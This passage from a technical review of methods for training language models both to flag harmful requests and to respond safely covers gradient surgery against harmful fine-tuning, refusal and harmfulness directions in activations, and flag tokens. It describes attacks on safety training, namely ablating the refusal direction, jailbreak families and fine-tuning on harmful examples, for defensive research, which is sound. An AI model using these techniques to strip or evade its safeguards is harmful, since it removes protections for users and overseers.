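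When Romanian, which had far less data, replaced Chinese, a fixed 30/70 split gave better test results on both languages than any of the specialised methods, whose weights stayed close to equal. Xin and colleagues also tried using the extra computation these methods require to train a bigger model instead. A network four times as deep improved results on both languages and trained slightly faster than the original network did with one of the specialised methods.

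Kurin and colleagues think equal weights are usually good enough with proper regularization, but Xin and colleagues found that the specialised methods often end up at a different point on the trade-off curve from equal weights. The second finding matters more for a model that both flags harm and responds, because its developer may well want to give up a little of one skill for the other. GradNorm's original results also fit this finding. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on indoor scenes, a network with fixed weights did about as well as one whose weights kept changing.

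The question may still be open. Sweeping fixed weights is guaranteed to find every best trade-off only if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and neural network losses are not, so surgery could in principle reach a trade-off that no fixed γ reaches. Kurin and colleagues didn't test CAGrad, and they acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in other settings. On street scenes, Shi and colleagues later found a relative depth error of 88.3 with CAGrad and 116.0 with plain joint training, but their baseline used equal weights, so a better γ might have closed the gap.

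The other argument for adaptive methods is that they reduce tuning. Chen and colleagues point out that the compute needed for a grid search over task weights grows exponentially with the number of tasks. That is a serious problem with forty tasks, but flagging and responding are only two, so there is only one ratio to search.

### Surgery to protect refusals

The first safety applications come from a slightly different problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and a few harmful questions with compliant answers can undo the model's refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, treat this as training on two tasks, the customer's and safety. At each step the method computes one gradient from the customer's data and one from a small trusted set of harmful prompts. If they conflict, it projects only the customer's gradient:

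g′_user = g_user − (⟨g_user, g_align⟩ / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

It then adds the whole safety gradient. In the two-weight example, this gives (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3). Flagging gets the full 2η that it would have gotten alone, while responding, the unprotected task, gets 6η instead of 8η.

The safety loss is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Minimizing this loss trains the model to answer harmful prompts as it did before fine-tuning, which is a more specific target than producing a particular refusal.

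Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients for customer data with different shares of harmful examples. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. The conflict thus came from data that taught the model to comply with harmful requests. A developer who trains a model to flag harm and respond safely would not include such data on purpose, so these figures aren't evidence that the two skills conflict.

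In the main experiment, Gemma 3 4B learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 examples, some of them replaced with harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 then checked Gemma's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. With 25% harmful data, Llama Guard flagged 53.8% of responses after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5% when 100 safety examples were mixed into the data, and 4.2% with SafeGrad. With 5% harmful data, mixing in safety examples did as well as SafeGrad (3.1% flagged against 3.3%). Sentiment accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% throughout.

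SafeGrad's advantage over mixing probably doesn't come from the projection alone. Mixing makes safety examples about 9% of the training data, while SafeGrad draws a batch of them at every step and weights it equally with the customer's batch. SafeGrad also uses the KL loss. When Yi and colleagues replaced this loss with an ordinary loss on refusals, at 20% harmful data, the share of flagged responses rose from 4.4% to 11.7%, compared with 32.7% for mixing. Some of the remaining gap may come from the extra weight on safety. A run with the same losses and weights but no projection would show how much of the gap that weight explains.

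SafeGrad also uses more GPU resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Measured as GPU memory multiplied by time, it used almost four times as much with the KL loss and about twice as much with the ordinary loss.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a more even-handed version. When the customer's gradient and the safety gradient conflict, the method corrects one of the two, chosen at random, so that neither task is systematically favored. The paper reports conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. This is compatible with the average cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found for harmless data, since an average close to zero can include many steps where the cosine is negative.

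### SafeGrad against mixing in refusals

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared SafeGrad with mixing when all the training data was harmless. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. For the safety data, they used 47 of the original model's refusals. One version of mixing added each refusal once, and another added each one five times so that the model saw refusals about as often as with SafeGrad.

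They used Qwen3Guard to judge the answers to 291 harmful prompts in each language, and used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest to measure over-refusal. The table averages results over the two training seeds they used to compare the repairs.

| Training | Refusals seen in training | Korean answers to harmful prompts flagged | Harmless English prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 5.2% | 9.6% |
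| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| SafeGrad | about 684 | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Mixing, one copy | 141 | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| Mixing, five copies | 705 | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Five copies lowered the Korean rate by 2.7 points more than SafeGrad did (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2), but the model's refusal rate on harmless English prompts was 5.2 points higher. Nikkumbh and colleagues found no difference in the quality of ordinary answers. SafeGrad added about 14% to training time. This was much less than in Yi and colleagues' tests, partly because each step used only four refusals alongside 32 ordinary examples.

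Nikkumbh and colleagues describe the two repairs as different points on a trade-off. But going from five copies to one barely changed over-refusal, so using fewer copies may not be enough to match SafeGrad. The KL loss alone, without the projection, could explain SafeGrad's lower over-refusal, since it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and the original model refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts. They ran each repair in a single untuned configuration and took the refusals from the benchmark they tested on, though with different prompts, so the ranking could change with other settings or benchmarks.

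### How far to trust a guard's scores

All the harm figures in these two papers' main comparisons come from a guard, and *Lost in Refusal* gives reasons to be careful with them. Pooled over three seeds, ordinary fine-tuning raised the flagged share of Korean answers by 12.7 points on harmful prompts and 5.5 points on harmless ones. If the 5.5-point increase came entirely from the guard reacting to the new style of answer, the real rise on harmful prompts would be 7.2 points.

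Nikkumbh and colleagues also asked people to read the Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. For one seed, the guard measured a rise of 14.1 points. Three native speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, roughly 40% to 75% of the guard's figure. One author read smaller samples and detected no rise. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the guard measured a rise of 21 points, but only two of four readers detected any.

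Nobody read the answers from SafeGrad or from mixing. Mixing teaches the model to refuse explicitly, and the guard may recognise explicit refusals more easily than other safe answers, so part of mixing's advantage in Korean could come from how the guard classifies answers. The same caution applies to Yi and colleagues' scores, although it would take strong evidence to show that style alone explains a drop as large as 54% to 4%.

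An experiment on joint training would have the same problem if it used a guard to grade the responses. Learning to flag could change how the model phrases its answers, and the new phrasing could change the guard's score even if the answers were no more or less harmful. An easy check is to score answers to harmless prompts with the same guard, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did.

### Surgery on a model that also flags

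SafeGrad and *Lost in Refusal* both protect a model's safe responding while it learns something else, and a separate guard flags harm. Yi and colleagues' classification tasks are the closest either comes to joint training. In those tasks, the model learned to produce short labels while gradient surgery protected its refusals. Averaged over the different shares of harmful data, accuracy was 93.7% on sentiment and 85.9% on news topics, compared with 94.3% and 86.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

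Those small losses suggest that a model can learn to label text without giving up its refusals. Harm labels could be harder to learn, because the model would have to label and refuse the same prompts. To test this, a developer could replace the customer's task with flagging and compare SafeGrad with a sweep of γ that uses the same losses and amount of computation.

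## How models represent harmfulness and refusal

Gradients show how each task would change the shared weights during training. Other researchers have looked in finished chat models for the activations that carry information about harm and those that control refusal. Several groups have found the two in different places. If the model stores harmfulness and refusal separately, perhaps a developer can train flagging and responding together without either one disturbing the other.

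### Finding a direction and steering along it

For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The list is a point in a space with as many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that the point lies further along a concept's direction when the concept is present.

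To find a direction for harm, a researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the activations h at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts).

The researcher then scales v to length 1. For example, in two dimensions, averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones would give a difference of (4, 0) and a direction of (1, 0). A new prompt with activations (4, 3) would score 4 along that direction, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

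This score shows only a correlation. If the harmful prompts were also shorter or ruder, the direction might track length or rudeness instead. To test for causation, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, h′ = h + αv, and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes the direction from the activations, h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Arditi and colleagues made the method well known in 2024 with *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In open models of several families and sizes, removing one direction made it hard for the model to refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that more than one direction can control refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of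 up to five such directions at right angles to each other, and blends of those directions also controlled refusal.

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. A chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a difference between the two groups could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

### Reading harm before refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the fixed markers that a chat format puts between the user's message and the model's reply. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful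 requests when the markers were missing.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at two token positions. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to refused harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, so the same requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones. In a LessWrong post about the paper, the team points out another possible explanation for the second result. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, and the model might have misjudged these requests as harmless.

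Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. They then steered the models with each direction to test whether the two did different things. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show a difference.

They therefore designed a reply-inversion test, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm and tells it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model should then use a word of agreement for a harmful request and a word of refusal for a harmless one. When asked about baking a cake, the model said "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed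 the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The test's evidence about refusal is weaker, because adding the refusal direction also changed "Certainly" to "No" for the harmful request. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the direction makes the model produce words of refusal without changing its judgement of harm. If so, the unchanged "No" about the cake is little evidence about that judgement, since the direction would have produced "No" anyway. The result is also a problem for a model that flags harm by writing a verdict token, because the operator sees only the verdict, and pushing the model towards refusal turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

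Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the harmfulness half of the experiment on newer models. Steering flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies on Llama, so the causal evidence from this repeat comes from Qwen.

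The harm signal can still be useful for flagging. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a prompt by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts. It correctly classified 75% of one class of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

### How far apart the two really are

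Other studies also find that models can represent harm without refusing. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless prompts with a single direction in 12 models, including base models and models modified to remove refusals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm was easiest to detect in the middle layers of a multilingual model, around layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer (cosine at most 0.10), and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The model detected harm similarly across languages but refused unevenly, which fits with detection and refusal being separate steps.

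A harm direction may not measure harm alone, though. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A score that depends on whether a request ends in a full stop or a particular noun is a poor measure of the request's danger. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly warns that directions can track surface wording and look accurate until someone tests them on a different kind of data.

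The small cosines also depend on comparing different token positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token. When he took both directions from the instruction token and standardized the activations, the cosine was 0.977. Such a high value was close to inevitable because the two sets of prompts used to find the directions overlapped. Even so, a cosine of 0.1 or 0.16 partly reflects the researcher's choice of token positions.

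### Harm that appears during the answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then into the models' own replies. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using Zhao and colleagues' two token positions. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged between layers 20 and 28. Qwen had no such peak in its middle layers, and the cosine similarity between its directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, so the pattern in Llama isn't universal.

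To study replies, they averaged each reply's activations over its first 32 tokens. They computed a second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and a second refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies.

Chua and colleagues then tested three families of successful jailbreaks on Llama. Before the model wrote anything, the first family registered as harmful but produced little refusal signal, the second produced a refusal signal but did not register as harmful, and the third did neither. During the replies, the first two families produced signals like those of ordinary harmful answers on both new directions, and the third produced a moderate signal. They conclude that the model recognises harm as it writes, even if it missed the harm in the prompt, but that by then it is too late to change its response.

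Harmful replies differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary, and a model's activations reflect the text it has just written. A high score could therefore mean only that the reply is about weapons, for example, and not that the model has represented it as something to avoid. The scores are projections, which can't distinguish between these two explanations. The difference may not matter much for flagging, since a probe could use the signal either way.

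Behaviour shows a similar gap between flagging and acting. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user. When asked separately about a task's pages, models that reasoned first said to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. Yet asking them for a judgement at the final confirmation reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points.

### Training the two directions together

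HARC stands for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", and Chua and colleagues' aim was to make recognition of harm lead reliably to refusal. Their method trains an adapter on harmful and harmless prompts in equal numbers. At a few selected layers, it computes the cosine between the model's activations and each direction. Call these cosines p_harm, at the last token of the instruction, and p_ref, at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt the coupling loss is

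L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

with a margin m of 0.5. If p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and it reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both cosines down to zero or below. The method applies the same loss to the reply, using the directions from the first 32 tokens. Every 200 steps it measures the directions again, because training gradually moves them.

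The last two terms in the training loss are an ordinary loss on refusals to harmful prompts and a KL loss like SafeGrad's, but applied to harmless prompts instead of harmful ones. Chua and colleagues gave the KL term ten times the weight of each of the other terms because they considered general ability the easiest thing to damage.

The table compares the original models with HARC and, for the smaller models, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals. For the jailbreak score, a judge model rates replies to four families of jailbreaks from 1 to 5. The average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it isn't strictly the share of attacks that succeed. The capability score is the average over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation.

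| Model | Training | Jailbreak score | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
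| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 0.618 | 4.8% | 0.793 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HARC | 0.064 | 6.5% | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 0.523 | 0.4% | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | HARC | 0.148 | 3.5% | 0.785 |

On the two smaller models, the average jailbreak score fell by factors of 4.67 and 4.75. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, and capability hardly changed. The larger models also became much more robust to jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for the larger Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for the larger Qwen.

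Coupling accounts for only part of the improvement in robustness. Chua and colleagues also trained the smaller models with only the refusal and KL terms and tested them on three of the jailbreak families, where lower scores are better. Llama's score fell from 0.492 for the original model to 0.233 without coupling and 0.120 with it, so the refusal and KL terms alone produced about 70% of the drop. Qwen's scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173, so those terms produced about half of the drop. Coupling also lowered over-refusal, from 6.5% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% on Qwen.

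The part of the loss that acts on replies added little robustness. Coupling only on the prompt scored 0.120 on Llama, the same as the full method, and 0.147 on Qwen, slightly better than the full method's 0.173. But the full method had the lowest over-refusal. These comparisons used one training seed, so the small differences may be noise.

### Do separate directions prevent interference?

The argument holds for some of the weights. Suppose a layer writes directly into the activations from which the model reads both harm and refusal. Training on harm changes that layer's output along the harmfulness direction, and training on refusal changes it along the refusal direction. If these directions are perpendicular, the inner product of the two gradients on the layer's weights is zero, so the two kinds of training don't conflict to first order.

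Earlier layers don't get the same protection. Imagine that an early layer outputs two numbers, a and b, and a later layer computes

harm score = a,

refusal score = b − a.

In the later layer, the two scores are separate coordinates, so their directions are at right angles. But their gradients with respect to (a, b) are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of about −0.71. A step of size η that raises the refusal score lowers a by η and raises b by η, so the refusal score rises by 2η and the harm score falls by η. Training this model to refuse a harmful prompt would therefore make it worse at flagging that prompt.

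In real models, as in toy examples, directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. To find directions that barely affected each other, they had to train for that property explicitly. Because both directions controlled refusal, the experiment doesn't measure how strongly harmfulness and refusal interact.

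Reblitz-Richardson compared a model's refusal direction with its direction for moral judgement, meaning whether the model approves or disapproves of what someone did. He took both directions from the same token, just before the reply. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. Despite these similar cosines, removing the refusal direction affected moral judgement much more in Llama than in OLMo. Accuracy on moral judgements fell from 0.75 to 0.73 in OLMo and from 0.75 to 0.604 in Llama, where removing random directions left it at about 0.747.

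Cosines near 0.1 at that token are well within the range for unrelated directions. The activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and unrelated directions that follow the same pattern of variation can have cosines as high as 0.41 in OLMo and 0.51 in Llama.

The best evidence that flagging and responding interfere little comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal representation of harm barely changed. Training can evidently change a model's responses a lot without erasing the information that a detector uses. However, the study trained models to comply rather than to respond safely, and it measured the effect on activations. It didn't test whether the models could still write a correct flag, or whether learning to flag would change the models' refusals.

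A written flag may also be more exposed to interference than a probe. A probe can read harm at the last token of the instruction, but a verdict token comes after the end of the prompt, where a refusal would also begin. The model therefore has to carry the information about harm to the position where it decides how to respond. None of these experiments trained one model to both flag and respond and compared it with separately trained models, so low interference is still only inferred from the geometry.

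### Does coupling turn one error into another?

If joint training did tie harm recognition to refusal, the model would refuse harmless requests that it wrongly flagged and answer harmful requests that it failed to recognise.

Zhao and colleagues made ordinary chat models refuse harmless requests by steering them along the harmfulness direction. A false signal of harm can therefore cause over-refusal even in a model that wasn't trained to flag harm. Training one model both to flag harm and to respond might strengthen this link, or make refusal affect the judgement of harm in turn, but how much it does either is an open question.

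HARC's loss doesn't directly reward shared errors, because it has a separate term for each direction and each term uses the prompt's correct label. Raising p_ref on a harmful prompt lowers the loss by the same amount whether p_harm is high or low. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, but Chua and colleagues did not measure flagging accuracy before and after training. They also didn't report whether the harmless prompts the model refused were the ones with high harm scores.

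Over-refusal gives only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. Over-refusal fell on the two smaller models, which suggests that coupling does not necessarily spread false alarms. It rose on the larger ones, which might be due to coupling or simply to training on refusals, but no large model was trained without coupling for comparison.

HARC did little against one family of jailbreaks, lowering its score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen2.5-7B. After training, these prompts stayed close to harmless ones on both the harmfulness and refusal directions. The original models had missed both signals too, so coupling didn't create the problem. Chua and colleagues say the loss gives almost no gradient when activations are at right angles to both directions, but the gradient of a cosine is largest there. More likely, what the model learned from the training prompts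 did not carry over to this family.

To measure the effect, researchers would need a flag and a response for every prompt from two models, one trained with coupling and one trained with only the refusal and KL terms. If coupling spreads errors, wrong flags should come with wrong responses more often in the coupled model, even after adjusting for how often each model makes each error. Steering could then test the cause by pushing both models the same distance along the harmfulness direction on harmless prompts and comparing how many they refuse.

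## Experiments that train flagging and responding together

The separate directions inside chat models suggest that one set of weights could support both flagging harm and responding, but testing this directly requires training a model on both skills and measuring each. Several groups have trained such models, but most scored the flag and the reply together as one defence, so a loss in either skill could go unnoticed. The experiments with well-matched controls trained guard models, which don't answer users.

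### A harm score for every possible next word

Arora and colleagues built DIRECTOR in 2022, and its classification head takes part in choosing each word. At every step, the language head gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The classification head gives each word a probability that the text would be acceptable if that word came next. The model multiplies the two:

P(word) = (1/Z) · P_language(word) · P_acceptable(word)^γ,

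where Z makes the results add up to 1. The exponent γ sets how strongly the classification head steers the reply, and it can differ from the γ that weights flagging during training.

Suppose the language head gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a polite word 0.4, and the classification head scores them 0.1 and 0.9. With γ = 1, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling the insult has a probability of about 0.14. With γ = 5, the value in Arora and colleagues' best safety model, the insult's probability falls to about 1 in 40,000. With γ = 0, the classification head has no effect. A reply can therefore become safer even if the language head has learned nothing about safety.

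The DIRECTOR experiments started from BlenderBot, a chat model with 400 million parameters, and tested replies to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. Joint training raised the share of safe replies from 61% to 90%. In ordinary conversation, generation F1, which measures word overlap with a person's reply, was 0.156 for DIRECTOR and 0.159 for the original model.

The version with a frozen language model reached only 78%. Part of the gap between it and the jointly trained version may come from how much of the network could learn to flag, rather than from any benefit of sharing the network with the language task. The frozen version's classification head was a single layer working with activations that the network had learned for predicting words. In preliminary experiments, giving the head more layers of its own seemed to make it more accurate.

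A fairer comparison would train a separate classifier of the same size on the same labels, then multiply its probabilities with the language model's in the same way. The study's closest comparison is FUDGE, an earlier method in which a separate classifier adjusts the probabilities of the language model's ten most likely words at each step. Only 62.8% of its replies were safe. But its classifier had 300 million parameters, and it couldn't choose a safe word outside the top ten, whereas DIRECTOR rescores the whole vocabulary.

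The outside classifier that scored the replies was trained on the same safety data sets as the classification head, so the two may miss the same kinds of harm. People also judged 150 replies from each model and found 107 (71%) of DIRECTOR's safe, against 54 (36%) of the original model's. This confirms a large improvement, but 43 of DIRECTOR's replies were still not judged safe. Arora and colleagues show examples in which the head gives toxic words low scores, but these examples don't measure how much harm it would catch or how often it would flag harmless text.

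One result suggests that sharing the weights hurt performance. In some experiments, the language head's perplexity rose slightly above the original model's, which means it predicted text slightly less well. Arora and colleagues suspect that the shared decoder could not model two tasks as well as one, and suggest that a larger model might avoid the problem.

### Flags that the model writes into its own answers

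In the red-flag method of Xhonneux and colleagues, the flag is one more token in the text, and training tries to leave everything else as it was. They collected harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from chat models and sampling 32 answers to each harmful prompt. For each harmful answer, the training procedure draws a position at random, with early positions more likely, and inserts the flag there. The loss is

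L = 3 L_flag + D_after + 8 D_harmless.

L_flag is the sum of −log P(flag) over every position from a chosen minimum up to the one drawn. If the minimum is 16 and position 20 is drawn, the model learns to produce the flag at positions 16 to 20. D_after is a KL divergence on the rest of the harmful answer. It compares the model's predictions after the flag with the original model's predictions for the same text without the flag. D_harmless is the same kind of comparison on ordinary instructions, with no flag.

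The minimum position keeps flagging from interfering with responding. Without it, the model also learns to flag immediately after the prompt, before it has written anything. Xhonneux and colleagues note that this makes the flag more probable in refusals too, so a safe reply to a harmful request could be flagged. They used a minimum of 16 for Llama 3.2 and Mistral and none for Phi-3.5.

The tests used 159 harmful prompts and counted either a refusal or a sufficiently probable flag as a successful defence. For all three models, the defence was almost perfect when an attacker wrote the opening of the answer, and when an attacker sampled up to 16 answers to the same prompt. Removing the refusal direction, which requires access to the model's weights, broke the defence in Mistral and Phi-3.5, but Llama still raised the flag. The flag also worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although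 training had used only single exchanges.

The models retained their general ability well, scoring close to the original models on tests of knowledge and science. In a separate check, a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics scored 61.0% without the red-flag adapter, 62.2% with it attached, and 59.4% with it attached twice.

To measure false alarms, they used 159 harmless prompts and again counted refusals and flags together. After an attacker had fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples, a flag trained at varying positions gave a much better trade-off between catching harm and raising false alarms than one trained only at the start of the reply. The two had performed about equally well against most of the other attacks.

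Counting refusals and flags together makes sense for an operator who wants to know whether harmful text reaches the user. But the combined score can't show whether learning to flag changed how often the model refused, because a model that refused less and flagged more could get the same score. The study also had no separate detector trained on the same harmful answers, so it can't show whether one would have flagged harm more accurately.

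*SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the flag at the end of the answer, where the model can judge everything it has written. In the first stage of training, the model learns to explain why a text is harmful or harmless and then state its conclusion. In the second, it learns to answer questions and end each answer with the tag "harmful" or "harmless". A simple filter then shows the user answers tagged "harmless", with the tag removed, and replaces those tagged "harmful" with a fixed notice.

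The harmful examples in the second stage pair harmful questions with harmful answers, so the model practises complying with dangerous requests and a filter blocks the answers. This is a kind of joint training, but it does not aim to make the model itself respond safely. If the tag is wrong, the user sees the harmful answer.

The complete system reduced successful attacks on Vicuna, a chat model without much safety training. Averaged over nine jailbreaks and a run with none, the attack success rate fell after training from 61.1% to 5.2% on version 1.1 and from 57.8% to 7.2% on version 1.5. Scores on four general tests stayed within 1% of their original values.

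Llama 2 Chat, which had already gone through extensive safety training, refused 34.5% of harmless XSTest prompts before SELF-GUARD training and 16.5% after. Fine-tuning on full answers to every question, including harmful ones, would probably reduce refusals of all kinds, so the drop doesn't show that learning to flag taught the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues also skipped the first stage to see what the extra flagging practice added. Without that stage, attack success on the same set of jailbreaks rose from 5.2% to 9.8% for Vicuna 1.1 and from 7.2% to 18.9% for Vicuna 1.5, but fell slightly for Llama 2 Chat, from 4.8% to 4.0%. More flagging data usually made the system safer, but all the models compared had learned both skills, so these runs can't be used to detect negative transfer.

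Attack success is also an imperfect measure of the tag's accuracy. Wang and colleagues read the remaining failures and found that most were harmless answers to harmful questions, such as advice on empathy for a user who wanted to promote intolerance. The model had correctly tagged these answers as harmless, but they still counted as successful attacks.

One of their results suggests that the model that flags an answer doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. They used the trained Vicuna 1.1 as an outside guard for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they could not retrain, and attack success on questions from harmful categories fell by 42.9 percentage points. When the two Vicuna models tagged their own answers, it fell by 47.2 and 40.4 points. The comparison is rough because the models started from different levels of safety, but an operator could apparently get much the same protection by using the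 trained model as a guard, without retraining the chat model.

### One model that flags a request and then replies to it

In *SLM as Guardian* (2024), Kwon, Jeon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Korean language model both to judge whether a user's question is harmful and to write a safe reply if it is. This is the design closest to the joint model in question. A marker at the end of the input sets which task the model does. In judging mode, the first token it generates is the verdict. A service can send harmless questions to its main model and switch the small model to reply mode for harmful ones.

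The training loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_flag + λ L_reply,

with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing both terms by λ gives the joint loss from the opening section, with γ equal to (1 − λ)/λ. The training set had 25,000 harmful questions and 300,000 harmless ones. A much larger model, with 60 billion parameters, wrote the replies that the small one learned to imitate.

On 300 questions written by linguists, half of them harmful, the model passed every harmless question and flagged 84% of the harmful ones. On XSTest it passed 94% of the harmless prompts and flagged 88% of the harmful ones. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The model's average F1 on XSTest was 0.91, higher than GPT-4 Turbo (0.83) and the guard models WildGuard (0.74) and Llama Guard (0.70).

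Those gaps are poor evidence for joint training. Kwon and colleagues tested in Korean, but the rival guards were trained mainly on English data. Their own model was also trained on the harm categories that the linguists used to write the 300 questions. It was also weak against a well-known jailbreak, which raised its miss rate on another set of harmful questions from 8.6% to 46%.

Kwon and colleagues report that learning to write replies made the model better at flagging. They suggest that, because a good reply to a harmful question explains what is wrong with it, the replies may teach the model reasons as well as wording. They also found that training on 110,000 general instructions before the safety data improved flagging, which also suggests that learning to respond helps a model flag harm.

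The model's responding skill is narrow, however. It learned replies only to harmful questions, and in deployment it never has to help a user with a harmless one. It can't over-refuse in the usual way, because a harmless question reaches its reply mode only if it is wrongly flagged or the operator forces a safe reply. A chat model has to decide whether to help or refuse every time, and training on harm labels seems most likely to interfere with that decision.

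### Whether writing a reason improves the verdict

If replies improve flagging because they contain reasons, then reasons alone should help. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, with far better controls than the studies of complete systems. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 29,095 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Some models learned to write only a verdict, and others a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They used 15 random seeds for most versions and nine for those that gave reasons.

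The model gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict when the model is in use. Any benefit must come from how training on the extra sentence changes the weights. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote the training reasons after seeing each prompt and its correct label.

When Alderete and colleagues trained only an adapter, the reason raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones, from 78.7% to 82.7%. To find out where the 4.0 points came from, they replaced the reason with other sentences. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts that each version flagged in a separate test of 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

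| What the model learned to write | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| Verdict and one fixed sentence with no relevant content | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| Verdict and the reason for some other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| Verdict and the reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| Verdict and the prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

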